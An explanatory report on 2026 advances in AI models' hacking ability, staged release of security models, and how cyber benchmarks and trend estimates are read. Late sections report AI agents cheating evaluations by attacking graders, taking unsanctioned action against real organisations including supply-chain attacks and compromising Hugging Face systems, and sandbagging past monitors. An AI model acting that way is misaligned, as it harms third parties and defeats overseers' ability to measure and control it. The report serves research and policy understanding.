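# Jumps in AI hacking ability and the staged release of security-relevant models

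## The decision and the terms needed to follow it

During 2026, several AI models became much better at finding security flaws in software and turning those flaws into working attacks. In response, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave the strongest versions to selected security teams first and never released some versions to anyone else. Google now also offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual limits on hacking, as Shao reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026).

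Staged release can give defenders a head start. If the people who maintain browsers, operating systems and power grids get a strong model some months before criminals and hostile governments have a comparable one, they can use those months to find and repair flaws. The drawback is that everyone outside the chosen group goes without the model, including many people with software to protect. The head start is worth having only if the model is stronger than what attackers already use, so the decision has to begin with measuring the model's hacking ability.

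### One flaw, from discovery to fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, usually an ordinary programming mistake, that lets someone make the software do something its owner did not authorise. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's researchers used a model called GPT-5.6-Cyber to look for vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes one they found. V8 speeds up code by compiling it and leaving out safety checks that seem unnecessary. In one place the compiler wrongly skipped a check while converting values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. If a web page then uses that number as a position in an array, a numbered list of items in memory, the compiler may assume the position is inside the list and skip that check too. The page can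 then read or overwrite memory that belongs to something else.

Until OpenAI reported it, this flaw was a zero-day, meaning a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, so no fix existed. An attacker also needs an exploit, which is working code or input that uses the vulnerability. V8 is designed to make this harder by confining this kind of damage to a walled-off region of memory. Getting out of that region generally takes another flaw, which GPT-5.6-Cyber also found. Two or more vulnerabilities used in sequence make an exploit chain. OpenAI's researchers checked the findings and told Google privately, and Google fixed the flaw, now listed as CVE-2026-15903 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

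A fix protects users only once they install it, and attackers routinely compare the old code with the new to learn where the flaw was. Someone who is good at writing exploits can therefore do damage without discovering a flaw themselves. Finding flaws and exploiting them are separate skills, and a model can have one and mostly lack the other. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading public model in early 2026, found a batch of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, according to Anthropic's account, which Willison quoted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

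In the V8 story, a defender and an attacker would act the same way until the defender messages Google. Both would search for the flaw and want an exploit. The attacker would use it to break in, while the defender would use it to prove to a busy maintainer that the problem is real, judge how bad it is, and test whether the repair works. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come before a patch or a break-in.

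OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives a sharper example. A user asks for a demonstration exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers a scanner instead. For a vetted user, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. When the user then asks for a test against a live web address, GPT-5.5 declines even with vetted access, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for a smaller group, builds the attack and tries it on a test service. A tester hired by the site's owner and a criminal would make the same request, and its wording doesn't show who the user is or whether the owner agreed.

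For this reason, developers now check users as well as requests. Their safeguards against misuse include training a model to refuse, automatically filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring, and checking accounts. Under a trusted access scheme, the developer relaxes some of these safeguards only for people whose identity and work it has verified.

### Three meanings of "jump"

People who say that AI hacking ability jumped in 2026 may mean that it broke from its earlier trend, that it crossed a threshold a company had set in advance, or that its effects on real software changed. One of these can happen without the others, more often than you would think from the headlines, so each needs its own evidence.

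In the strict sense, a jump is a rise larger than the earlier trend predicts, and its size is clearest in months ahead of trend. If scores on a test have been rising four points a month with successive models, a score of 70 when the trend predicts 50 is a jump of five months.

A steep rise in scores counts as a jump only if it breaks from the earlier trend. In capture-the-flag tasks, which are security puzzles solved by breaking into a test system and retrieving a hidden string, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it expected its coming models to stay on that trajectory. A model that did so would be a very fast improvement but not a jump. Irregular, a security firm that tested GPT-6 Astra together with OpenAI, used the phrase "sharp increase" in the title of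 its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but two results can't show whether an increase of that size broke from the trend.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, written down in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or hold back. OpenAI's are in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities, which has a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

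- it can find zero-days and build working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many well-protected and important real systems, without human help;
- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI rated High (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, 2026). OpenAI initially announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met that level. By then, OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections.

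Thresholds are attractive because a company that names one in advance, along with the consequence of crossing it, has less room to argue itself out of them when a valuable model is waiting. But the wording can leave room for judgment, since somebody still has to decide how many systems are "many". A model can also cross a threshold without a jump in ability. Suppose the developer's threshold in the invented example above is 80. The model that scored 70 was five months ahead of the trend but did not cross the threshold, while a later model that scores 81 when the trend predicts it would cross the threshold without being a surprise. The case of GPT-5.6-Cyber is somewhat similar to that of the first model, because it improved on its parent model at some of the tasks that OpenAI had trained it for but stayed below the Critical threshold.

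The remaining sense concerns consequences, and the evidence comes from people who receive bug reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains parts of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers, recalled months of worthless AI-written reports that nobody took seriously. Then, he said, "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched." The new reports were good. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, was spending hours a day on them. Willison had begun to collect such remarks the Friday before Anthropic announced its restricted model in April. They are impressions, not benchmark results, but they describe the practical effects that benchmarks are supposed to predict.

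A model's consequences can also change when its ability barely does. The first GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly refused fewer requests than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable. A lower price can also change the consequences. When Anthropic replaced Claude Mythos Preview with Claude Mythos 5, it told users to expect a model that was comparable or somewhat stronger in most cases, at less than half the price. Anyone searching a large body of code could then do more than twice as much searching on the same budget, which tests of the model's best performance would not measure.

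### Where staged release comes from

Staged release means giving a model to larger and larger groups, deciding before each expansion whether to go ahead. The practice has precedents in computer security and in AI.

The custom in security is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the maintainer privately, the maintainer prepares a fix, and the finder publishes the details once the fix is out or an agreed period has ended. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, normally gives maintainers 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which mediates between finders and software makers, has used 45 days. The custom is a compromise between immediate publication, which gives attackers the details while users have no defence, and open-ended secrecy, which lets a slow company leave its customers exposed for years.

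Anthropic followed this order with a bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Its researchers used Mythos Preview to find the 27-year-old bug, which let anyone crash an OpenBSD server by sending it a few pieces of data. Willison traced the fix to a patch dated 25 March 2026. Anthropic disclosed the bug publicly on 7 April, after users had had nearly two weeks to install the patch.

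Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced that same day, applies this order to an ability instead of a flaw by giving selected companies and maintainers the model first. The analogy is useful but limited. Publishing a flaw does little harm once it has been patched, but an ability can't be patched, so there is no obvious time to end the wait, and no outside party sets a deadline. The head start ends when others catch up. In February, OpenAI already expected many models with strong hacking skills to be widely available soon, including some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and nobody can take back.

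The AI precedent is GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it first published only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). It held back the larger versions, the training data and the training code. A version with 355 million parameters followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

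In between, OpenAI let outside researchers study the larger versions. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but the research gave some cause for concern. Readers in surveys by a Cornell University team gave the full model's text a credibility score of nearly 7 out of 10, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, a rate the company thought too low to rely on without other methods. Two computer science graduates from Brown University had already published their own reproduction of the full model in August.

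It is hard to say what the nine-month delay achieved. Misuse may have been rare because OpenAI waited, or because GPT-2 was of little use to anyone with bad intentions. The Brown copy shows more clearly that holding a model back works only as long as others cannot, or do not bother to, build the same thing. Critics at the time also suspected a publicity stunt. Willison raised the same suspicion about Mythos Preview, since calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement, but decided that this time the caution was probably justified.

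Staged release has changed in two ways since GPT-2. OpenAI published that model as files for anyone to download, so it could not withdraw a version once it was out. The restricted models of 2026 run on computers that their developers control or supervise, so a developer can withdraw them, as Anthropic temporarily did with Claude Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Claude Fable 5. OpenAI also divided GPT-2 by size, and everyone got each version at the same time, except for outside researchers who studied the larger versions early. Now the main division is between users. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, which the public gets with filters that pass flagged requests about hacking to a weaker model, and which selected defenders get with those filters lifted. Anthropic went from a restricted preview to that public version in nine weeks, a reversal that Axios pointed out in *Anthropic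 releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

### The releases of 2026

Anthropic uses "Mythos" for the version of a model offered to vetted users and "Fable" for the public version. It kept this distinction in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI uses "Cyber" for models with extra security training and fewer refusals. OpenAI's access programme was first called Trusted Access for Cyber. Its current form, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August: Blue, for general models with relaxed safeguards, and Red, for the Cyber models.

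Most of the dates below are those of the developers' own announcements, including OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. The date for GPT-5.4-Cyber is the least certain. AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic's Mythos for cybersecurity* places it in the week after Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5-Cyber has two dates because it had a limited preview in May, and The Hacker News (2026) counted June as its release.

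| Date in 2026 | Model | First users | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex, with Trusted Access for Cyber | General release; fewer restrictions for verified security workers | OpenAI |
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview, with Project Glasswing | Selected companies and maintainers | Nolan |
| Mid-April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Verified defenders | AlternativeTo |
| 7 May (preview), June (release) | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure | OpenAI; The Hacker News |
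| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners; public version is Fable 5 | Axios |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | General release, with filters on hacking requests | Shao |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved Daybreak Red users | OpenAI |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | General release; advanced security work for a small group of testers first | OpenAI |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Some Daybreak Red customers, the rest within weeks | OpenAI |
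| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations; public version is Fable 5.2 | Anthropic |

Anthropic also released an intermediate version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, again only to vetted partners, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### The questions in order

A developer with a new model, or an outsider judging what the developer did, faces the following questions in roughly this order. An early mistake affects the later answers. A company that overrates its model's hacking ability will keep useful tools from defenders, and one that underrates it will choose its first users too casually.

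1. How good is the model at discovery and at exploitation?
2. Is the rise larger than the earlier trend predicts?
3. Does the claim hold up on real software, in the eyes of the people who maintain it?
4. How do independent researchers and the company's board members read the evidence?
5. Should the model go to everyone, to everyone with safeguards, to selected users, or to nobody yet?
6. What should governments know beforehand, and what say should they have?
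7. Who gets the model first?
8. What must those users accept in return?
9. What has to be true before the next group gets it?

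## Measuring what a model can do

A claim that a model is good at hacking may be based on the model solving a puzzle, crashing a program, writing a working exploit or taking over a simulated company network. These are very different achievements, and the tests behind them also differ in how much help the model gets, how long it has and which of the usual defences it faces.

### Puzzles and crashes

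Capture-the-flag tasks are the simplest to grade, since the model either retrieves the hidden string or doesn't. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a suite of 96 narrow tasks of this kind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes them as ranging from problems for a data analyst with little knowledge of security to ones for specialists with ten or more years of experience. They cover skills such as attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). No model could complete the expert tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

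Each task tests one skill on a small system built to be broken into. A model can do well on all of them and still fail to navigate a program with millions of lines of code.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,507 historical flaws from 188 real software projects. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds open-source software huge numbers of random inputs to see what breaks. The model receives the code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. Each program is built with extra checks that crash it when it misuses memory. An attempt succeeds if the input crashes the old version but not the patched one, which ties the crash to the right flaw without a human judge.

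Human experts take about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. In 2025 the best models completed about 20% of the tasks in CyberGym, which tests this skill, at its standard setting. That setting gives the model a description of the flaw. The hardest setting gives no description, so the model must find a flaw by itself, while the easiest adds the patch and the place where the program crashed. The standard setting therefore falls between discovery and exploitation, because the model is told roughly where to look and only has to cause a crash, not break in. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor built from 920 flaws in 139 projects, covers finding the flaw, proving it and writing the patch, which is closer to a defender's job.

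### From a crash to a working exploit

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets after the crash. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the Chrome component described earlier, with V8's normal defences left on. The model sees the patch, so the benchmark tests exploitation, not discovery. The model works up through 16 capabilities in five tiers. It has to reach the flawed code, trigger the flaw, control memory inside V8's walled-off region, access memory outside that region, and finally take control of the program and run its own code.

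A grading program checks each rung. To test whether an exploit can read any part of memory, for instance, it puts a random number somewhere and sees whether the exploit returns it. The exploit has to work in three rounds with the memory rearranged each time, so a model can't pass by copying down an address it happened to see. These are the numbers of flaws on which selected models reached each tier, taking the best of three attempts:

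| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Controlled memory inside the region | Got outside the region | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview would have looked moderately better than GPT-5.5 if the test had measured only whether a model could trigger the flaw. Counting only code execution would have made GPT-5.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 look equally incapable.

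*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is broader and less detailed, with 898 tasks: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. The model starts with an input that triggers a flaw and must turn it into an exploit that runs code without permission. To prove success, it must retrieve a secret string it could not otherwise reach. An AI judge then checks the record of the attempt to see whether the exploit used the intended flaw. With a two-hour limit and the main defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 15.

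The judge makes a large difference to the results. Mythos Preview retrieved 226 strings and GPT-5.5 retrieved 210, but many of their exploits used some other flaw they found along the way. Counting strings instead of approved exploits cuts the gap between the two models from 37 tasks to 16. The string counts are arguably better for judging danger, because an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, but a maintainer who wants to know how urgent a particular repair is would prefer the counts of approved exploits.

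Wang and colleagues also reran the solved tasks with standard defences turned on, such as shuffling the locations of code and data in memory. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The widely quoted figures are therefore for software with weaker protection than most people have.

### Attacks on a simulated network

Real intruders have to combine many skills. AISI's cyber ranges test this ability by giving a model an objective inside a simulated network and leaving it to work out how to achieve it. "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. "Cooling Tower" adds operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment.

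AISI reports both the average number of steps completed and the number of complete attacks. The average is useful for comparing models that never finish. In its first round of tests, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps on The Last Ones, against 16 for Opus 4.6, and was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so that result is not evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

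Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, gives a more recent comparison. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) listed average success rates of 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. Epoch AI had checked with Irregular that different developers' figures were comparable. In September, Irregular measured 59% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Unless the benchmark changed between June and September, Astra was well ahead of Mythos 5 at this kind of work. Anthropic has since reported that Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 on its internal cyber tests.

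### Choices that move a score

The token budget limits how much text a model can read and write during an attempt, including its own reasoning. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it compares models over time, and up to 100 million on its ranges. AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the low limit understates what models can do. It keeps the limit because without it the newest models solve nearly everything, so their scores don't show which model is ahead.

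A tight limit also lowers some models' scores more than others'. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared models across seven benchmarks and found that newer ones usually gained more from a large budget, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably. ExploitGym shows the same pattern with time instead of tokens. Given six hours per task, Opus 4.6 had made nearly all its progress after 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after the second hour. A short test can therefore make a large difference between two generations look small. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of scores against budget. The high-budget end shows what a well-funded attacker could do, and the low-budget end shows what almost anyone could do. At AISI's prices, a 100-million-token run on a range cost about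 $85 with Opus 4.6, which a criminal gang could easily afford.

Time limits are also flawed, because a model on slow or busy servers gets less done in two hours. Lee and Brumley note that the number of steps models took under ExploitGym's time limit varied roughly eightfold. They instead capped attempts at 300 turns, each made up of one round of thinking and one action.

The number of attempts matters as much as their length. Pass@1 is the average share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of solving a task and its attempts are independent. The chance that it fails four times in a row is 0.75⁴, about 32%, so its pass@4 on that task is 68%. Now take a suite of ten tasks, in which the model always solves four, has a 25% chance at another four and cannot do the remaining two. Its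 scores are:

- pass@1 = (4 + 4 × 0.25) / 10 = 50%
- pass@4 = (4 + 4 × 0.68) / 10 ≈ 67%
- pass@16 = (4 + 4 × 0.99) / 10 ≈ 80%

More attempts would not raise the model's score above 80%. Readers can't convert one score into another without knowing how the successes are spread across the tasks. A model with a 50% chance of solving each of the ten tasks would also have a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@4 would be 94%.

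On CyScenarioBench, Astra averaged 59% and succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios, while Sol averaged 27% and succeeded at least once on six. The scenario counts are accurate, but they make the difference look smaller. Which measure is more useful depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. An attacker looking for an exploit on a private copy of a browser can fail a hundred times without anyone noticing, so the better guide is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. On someone else's live network, the first clumsy attempt may alert the security team, so the average is the better guide.

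A model also needs agent software to run its commands, return the results and keep the record of its work to a manageable length. When Lee and Brumley moved GPT-5.5 from their own plain software to OpenAI's Codex, it gained control of memory inside V8's region on 20 flaws instead of 13, and ran its own code on one flaw instead of none. The average cost of an attempt fell from $51 to $10. Automatic reminders to submit work and keep going helped GPT-5.5 in the middle of the ladder but cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's successes there from 16 to 8, as more of its runs ended early. None of these changes came close to making up the difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which suggests that the difference is mostly in the models.

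Scores also depend on whether safeguards are on. The main ExploitGym results come from trusted access, with the developers' filters off. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before its first action. OpenAI's published security scores for Astra likewise reflect Daybreak Blue access. Scores like these measure what a vetted user, or an attacker who has got past the safeguards, could do with the model. They are the right scores for deciding whether a model needs safeguards, but not for estimating what an ordinary customer can do with it.

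### Two checkpoints called Mythos Preview

AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview and published results from the older one first. That checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer one finished it in 6 of 10, and finished Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which ties it with the older checkpoint but puts it clearly behind the newer one.

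Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that this accounted for much of the public argument over whether Anthropic had exaggerated. The early checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5, but the companies in Project Glasswing received the stronger April version, so Anthropic's decision to restrict the model should be judged by that version.

Ten attempts per checkpoint is a small sample. If the two checkpoints were equally good and 9 of their 20 runs on The Last Ones succeeded, the newer one would still get six or more of those successes almost one time in five by chance. The evidence that it was stronger also includes results on Cooling Tower and other benchmarks. A safety decision based on an older checkpoint may be out of date by launch day, so a developer should test the version it intends to release, and test again if training continues.

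### Saturation, faulty tasks and contamination

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. With only 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest narrow tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six. Such results give only a lower bound on a model's ability. For Astra, OpenAI retired the two evaluations it had used for its High level because they were saturated. Discovering flaws is harder to measure than exploiting them. In June, Epoch AI could find no public benchmark that tested the discovery of flaws in source code and still had room for higher scores, whereas ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which test exploitation, then had plenty of room.

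The highest achievable score may also be well below 100%. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's flaws have descriptions too vague to identify them. ExploitGym includes flaws that perhaps nobody can turn into code execution, and its creators told Epoch AI that they thought 60–70% were exploitable with defences off. If the true share is 65%, Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 27% of the possible total, not 17%. A lower maximum means that models should be expected to reach it sooner, though their ranking stays the same.

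Grading can also overstate a model's ability, because the model may find the answer online or attack the grading system instead of the target. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model tried to cheat in ways like these, in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs according to The Decoder. AISI staff read the records by hand before publishing a score, and the institute knows of no successful cheat in its results.

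Contamination means that a model saw the answers, or something close to them, during training. Tests based on past flaws are especially prone to it because researchers publish detailed accounts of the interesting ones. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at its lowest reasoning effort, and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists that score among the model's achievements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model's tests and risks, presents the result more cautiously. On one task, Astra received the description and patch for a flaw from 2023 and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and used it to run its own code, which earned full marks under the scoring rules.

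OpenAI therefore built a fresh set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the end of Astra's training data. The model could not have read about them. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of OpenAI's tables, gives these scores:

| | Original ExploitBench | Fresh flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 11.5% |

Memory may explain only part of the fall from 100% to 39%. The new flaws may be harder, and the standard is stricter, since the original score gives credit for partial progress while OpenAI describes the fresh results in terms of running code. Comparing the two models on the same new flaws is safer, and Astra's score there is more than three times Sol's. On the old set, it was only about a quarter higher. Contamination may have raised both models' scores on that set, but saturation also hid much of the gap between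 them.

A new set of test problems is out of date as soon as the next model trains on the write-ups, so someone has to keep replacing it. SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test, instead uses private programs written for the purpose. That keeps the answers out of training data for longer, but it means testing on software that nobody relies on.

### What the tests leave out

A model tested on AISI's ranges starts with access to the network. In a real attack, it would first have to get in, for example by stealing a password or exploiting an internet-facing server. The ranges also have no security staff or tools that look for intruders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access. AISI plans ranges with monitoring and active responses, but the ones it used to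 test open-weight models in the summer still had neither.

Astra solved 100% of Irregular's small tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% of those in evasion (avoiding detection), where Sol had scored 51%. These results suggest that a model can become much better at breaking in while hardly improving at staying hidden, which tests on a range without alarms would not show.

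Tests on real, current products measure a model's ability more accurately. Irregular's FrontierCyber gives the model a goal, such as reading protected data from a phone, without planting a flaw for it to find. Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy challenges, 30% on the medium ones and 39% on the hard ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. Neither Astra nor Sol solved any of the seven most difficult challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

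OpenAI's own experts got a different result when they let Astra work on a hardened browser with up to 64 helper agents and no hints from humans. After 29 hours it had a working exploit chain against a version that turned out to lack some protections, and 12 hours later it had one for the official release. Both findings can be true because the targets and the effort differed. But a model's failure to break a target in an outside test with a limited budget is weak evidence that the target is safe.

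Making tests more realistic has risks. AISI compared a new range with an existing one in 122 runs with seven models. It gave the models open internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' filters. During the exercise, some agents took sustained action against real people and organisations, and AISI later investigated why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others install). OpenAI had a similar accident when agents working on ExploitGym compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The current version of ExploitGym keeps models offline and has 869 tasks instead of 898, so its scores are not directly comparable with the original ones.

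### When the model recognises a test

Models increasingly detect that they are being tested. Forkast reported that Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found signs of this in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. Hiding the test is difficult. In an AISI experiment, an agent inside a supposedly anonymous test environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of the people running it.

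The worry when measuring ability is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without its monitors noticing when researchers pushed it to evade them, though this is not evidence that Astra does so on its own initiative. Successes and failures therefore deserve different weight. A working exploit proves that the model can write one, whatever the model believed about its situation. A failure might come from inability, too small a budget, a refusal or a decision not to try, but a developer that wants to rule out a dangerous ability has to rely on failures.

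A model's awareness that it is being tested distorts tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set traps in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Yet AISI reported in September that Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Astra's perfect record in OpenAI's tests was a poor guide to its behaviour in AISI's simulations, perhaps because it recognised the traps or perhaps because the two situations were too different.

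### A checklist for reading a published cyber score

1. Find out what counts as success. If the answer is a crash, don't read the score as a rate of successful attacks.
2. See what the model had at the start: a description, the patch, a triggering input or a foothold in the network. Each one removes work that a real attacker might have to do.
3. Look up the limits on tokens, turns and time. If the score was still rising when the attempts ended, treat it as a minimum.
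4. Check the number of attempts, and compare pass@1 only with pass@1.
5. Ask which agent software the tester used and whether filters and the target's defences were on.
6. Match the checkpoint with the version that users will get, and the benchmark version with the one behind any older score.
7. Estimate the real maximum after removing faulty or impossible tasks. Near that maximum, a tie between two models means very little.
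8. Compare the publication dates of the flaws with the end of the model's training data, and give more weight to results on newer flaws.
9. Look for evidence that someone read the records of both successes and failures. Without it, a success may be a shortcut and a failure may be a refusal.

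## Testing whether a rise breaks the trend

A model can do very well on a sound test and still be in line with the trend. AI models have been getting better at hacking every few months, and a developer that held back every improvement would never release a new model. Comparing a new model with the trend shows whether plans based on the old pace, such as deadlines for new safeguards, need to change. It also gives a first guess at how long other developers will need to catch up. If a model is seven months ahead of the trend, models improving at the old pace would have reached the same ability seven months later.

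### From a score to a number of months

An analyst fits a line or curve to the scores of earlier frontier models, usually only those that beat every previous model when they came out. The analyst then extends this trend to the new model's release date and compares the predicted score with the real one. The new model's lead is the extra time the trend would have taken to reach the real score. If the trend is a straight line, the lead in months is the number of points above the line divided by the points gained per month.

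Time horizons need a different formula because they grow by doubling. A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated probability. AISI estimated, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If the horizon doubles every D months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start. The lead depends on the number of doublings between the predicted horizon and the observed one:

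lead = D × log₂(observed / predicted)

A model with four times the predicted horizon is two doublings ahead of the trend, which is 9.4 months if the horizon normally doubles every 4.7 months and 16 months if it doubles every eight.

The choice of D matters even more because it also changes the prediction. Suppose the best model has a horizon of one hour, and a new model reaches eight hours six months later. Three doublings normally take 14.1 months at the faster pace, so the new model is 8.1 months ahead of trend. At the slower pace they take 24 months, so it is 18 months ahead. Readers therefore need to know which trend line the analyst used to interpret such a figure.

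A lead also needs an error range, since models' scores scatter around any trend line. Epoch AI publishes one for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into a single scale of general ability. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. To get the range, Epoch AI refitted the line to 500 resampled versions of the data, then added the usual scatter of models around it. For early April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the line was at 159.6, and the 90% range for the next frontier model ran from 156.7 to 164.2. A model therefore had to be more than 4.6 points above the line, or almost four months ahead, to exceed the range. A forecaster in April would have had a wider range, because Epoch AI fitted this line with data up to June.

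For the Mythos Preview *System Card* (2026), Anthropic also repeated the analysis for each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break at release. If most do, the trend line is too flat or the error range too narrow, and one more apparent break is weak evidence that the trend has changed.

### How fast hacking ability was already growing

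In November 2025, AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon on its narrow hacking tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when the first reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps before answering) appeared. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI did not know whether their results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

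Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, made a separate estimate with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. AISI also used data from METR, a non-profit, to recalculate the trend in time horizons for software engineering, a broader skill that overlaps with hacking.

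| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026, since late 2024 | Hacking | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, since 2019 | Hacking | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | Hacking | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
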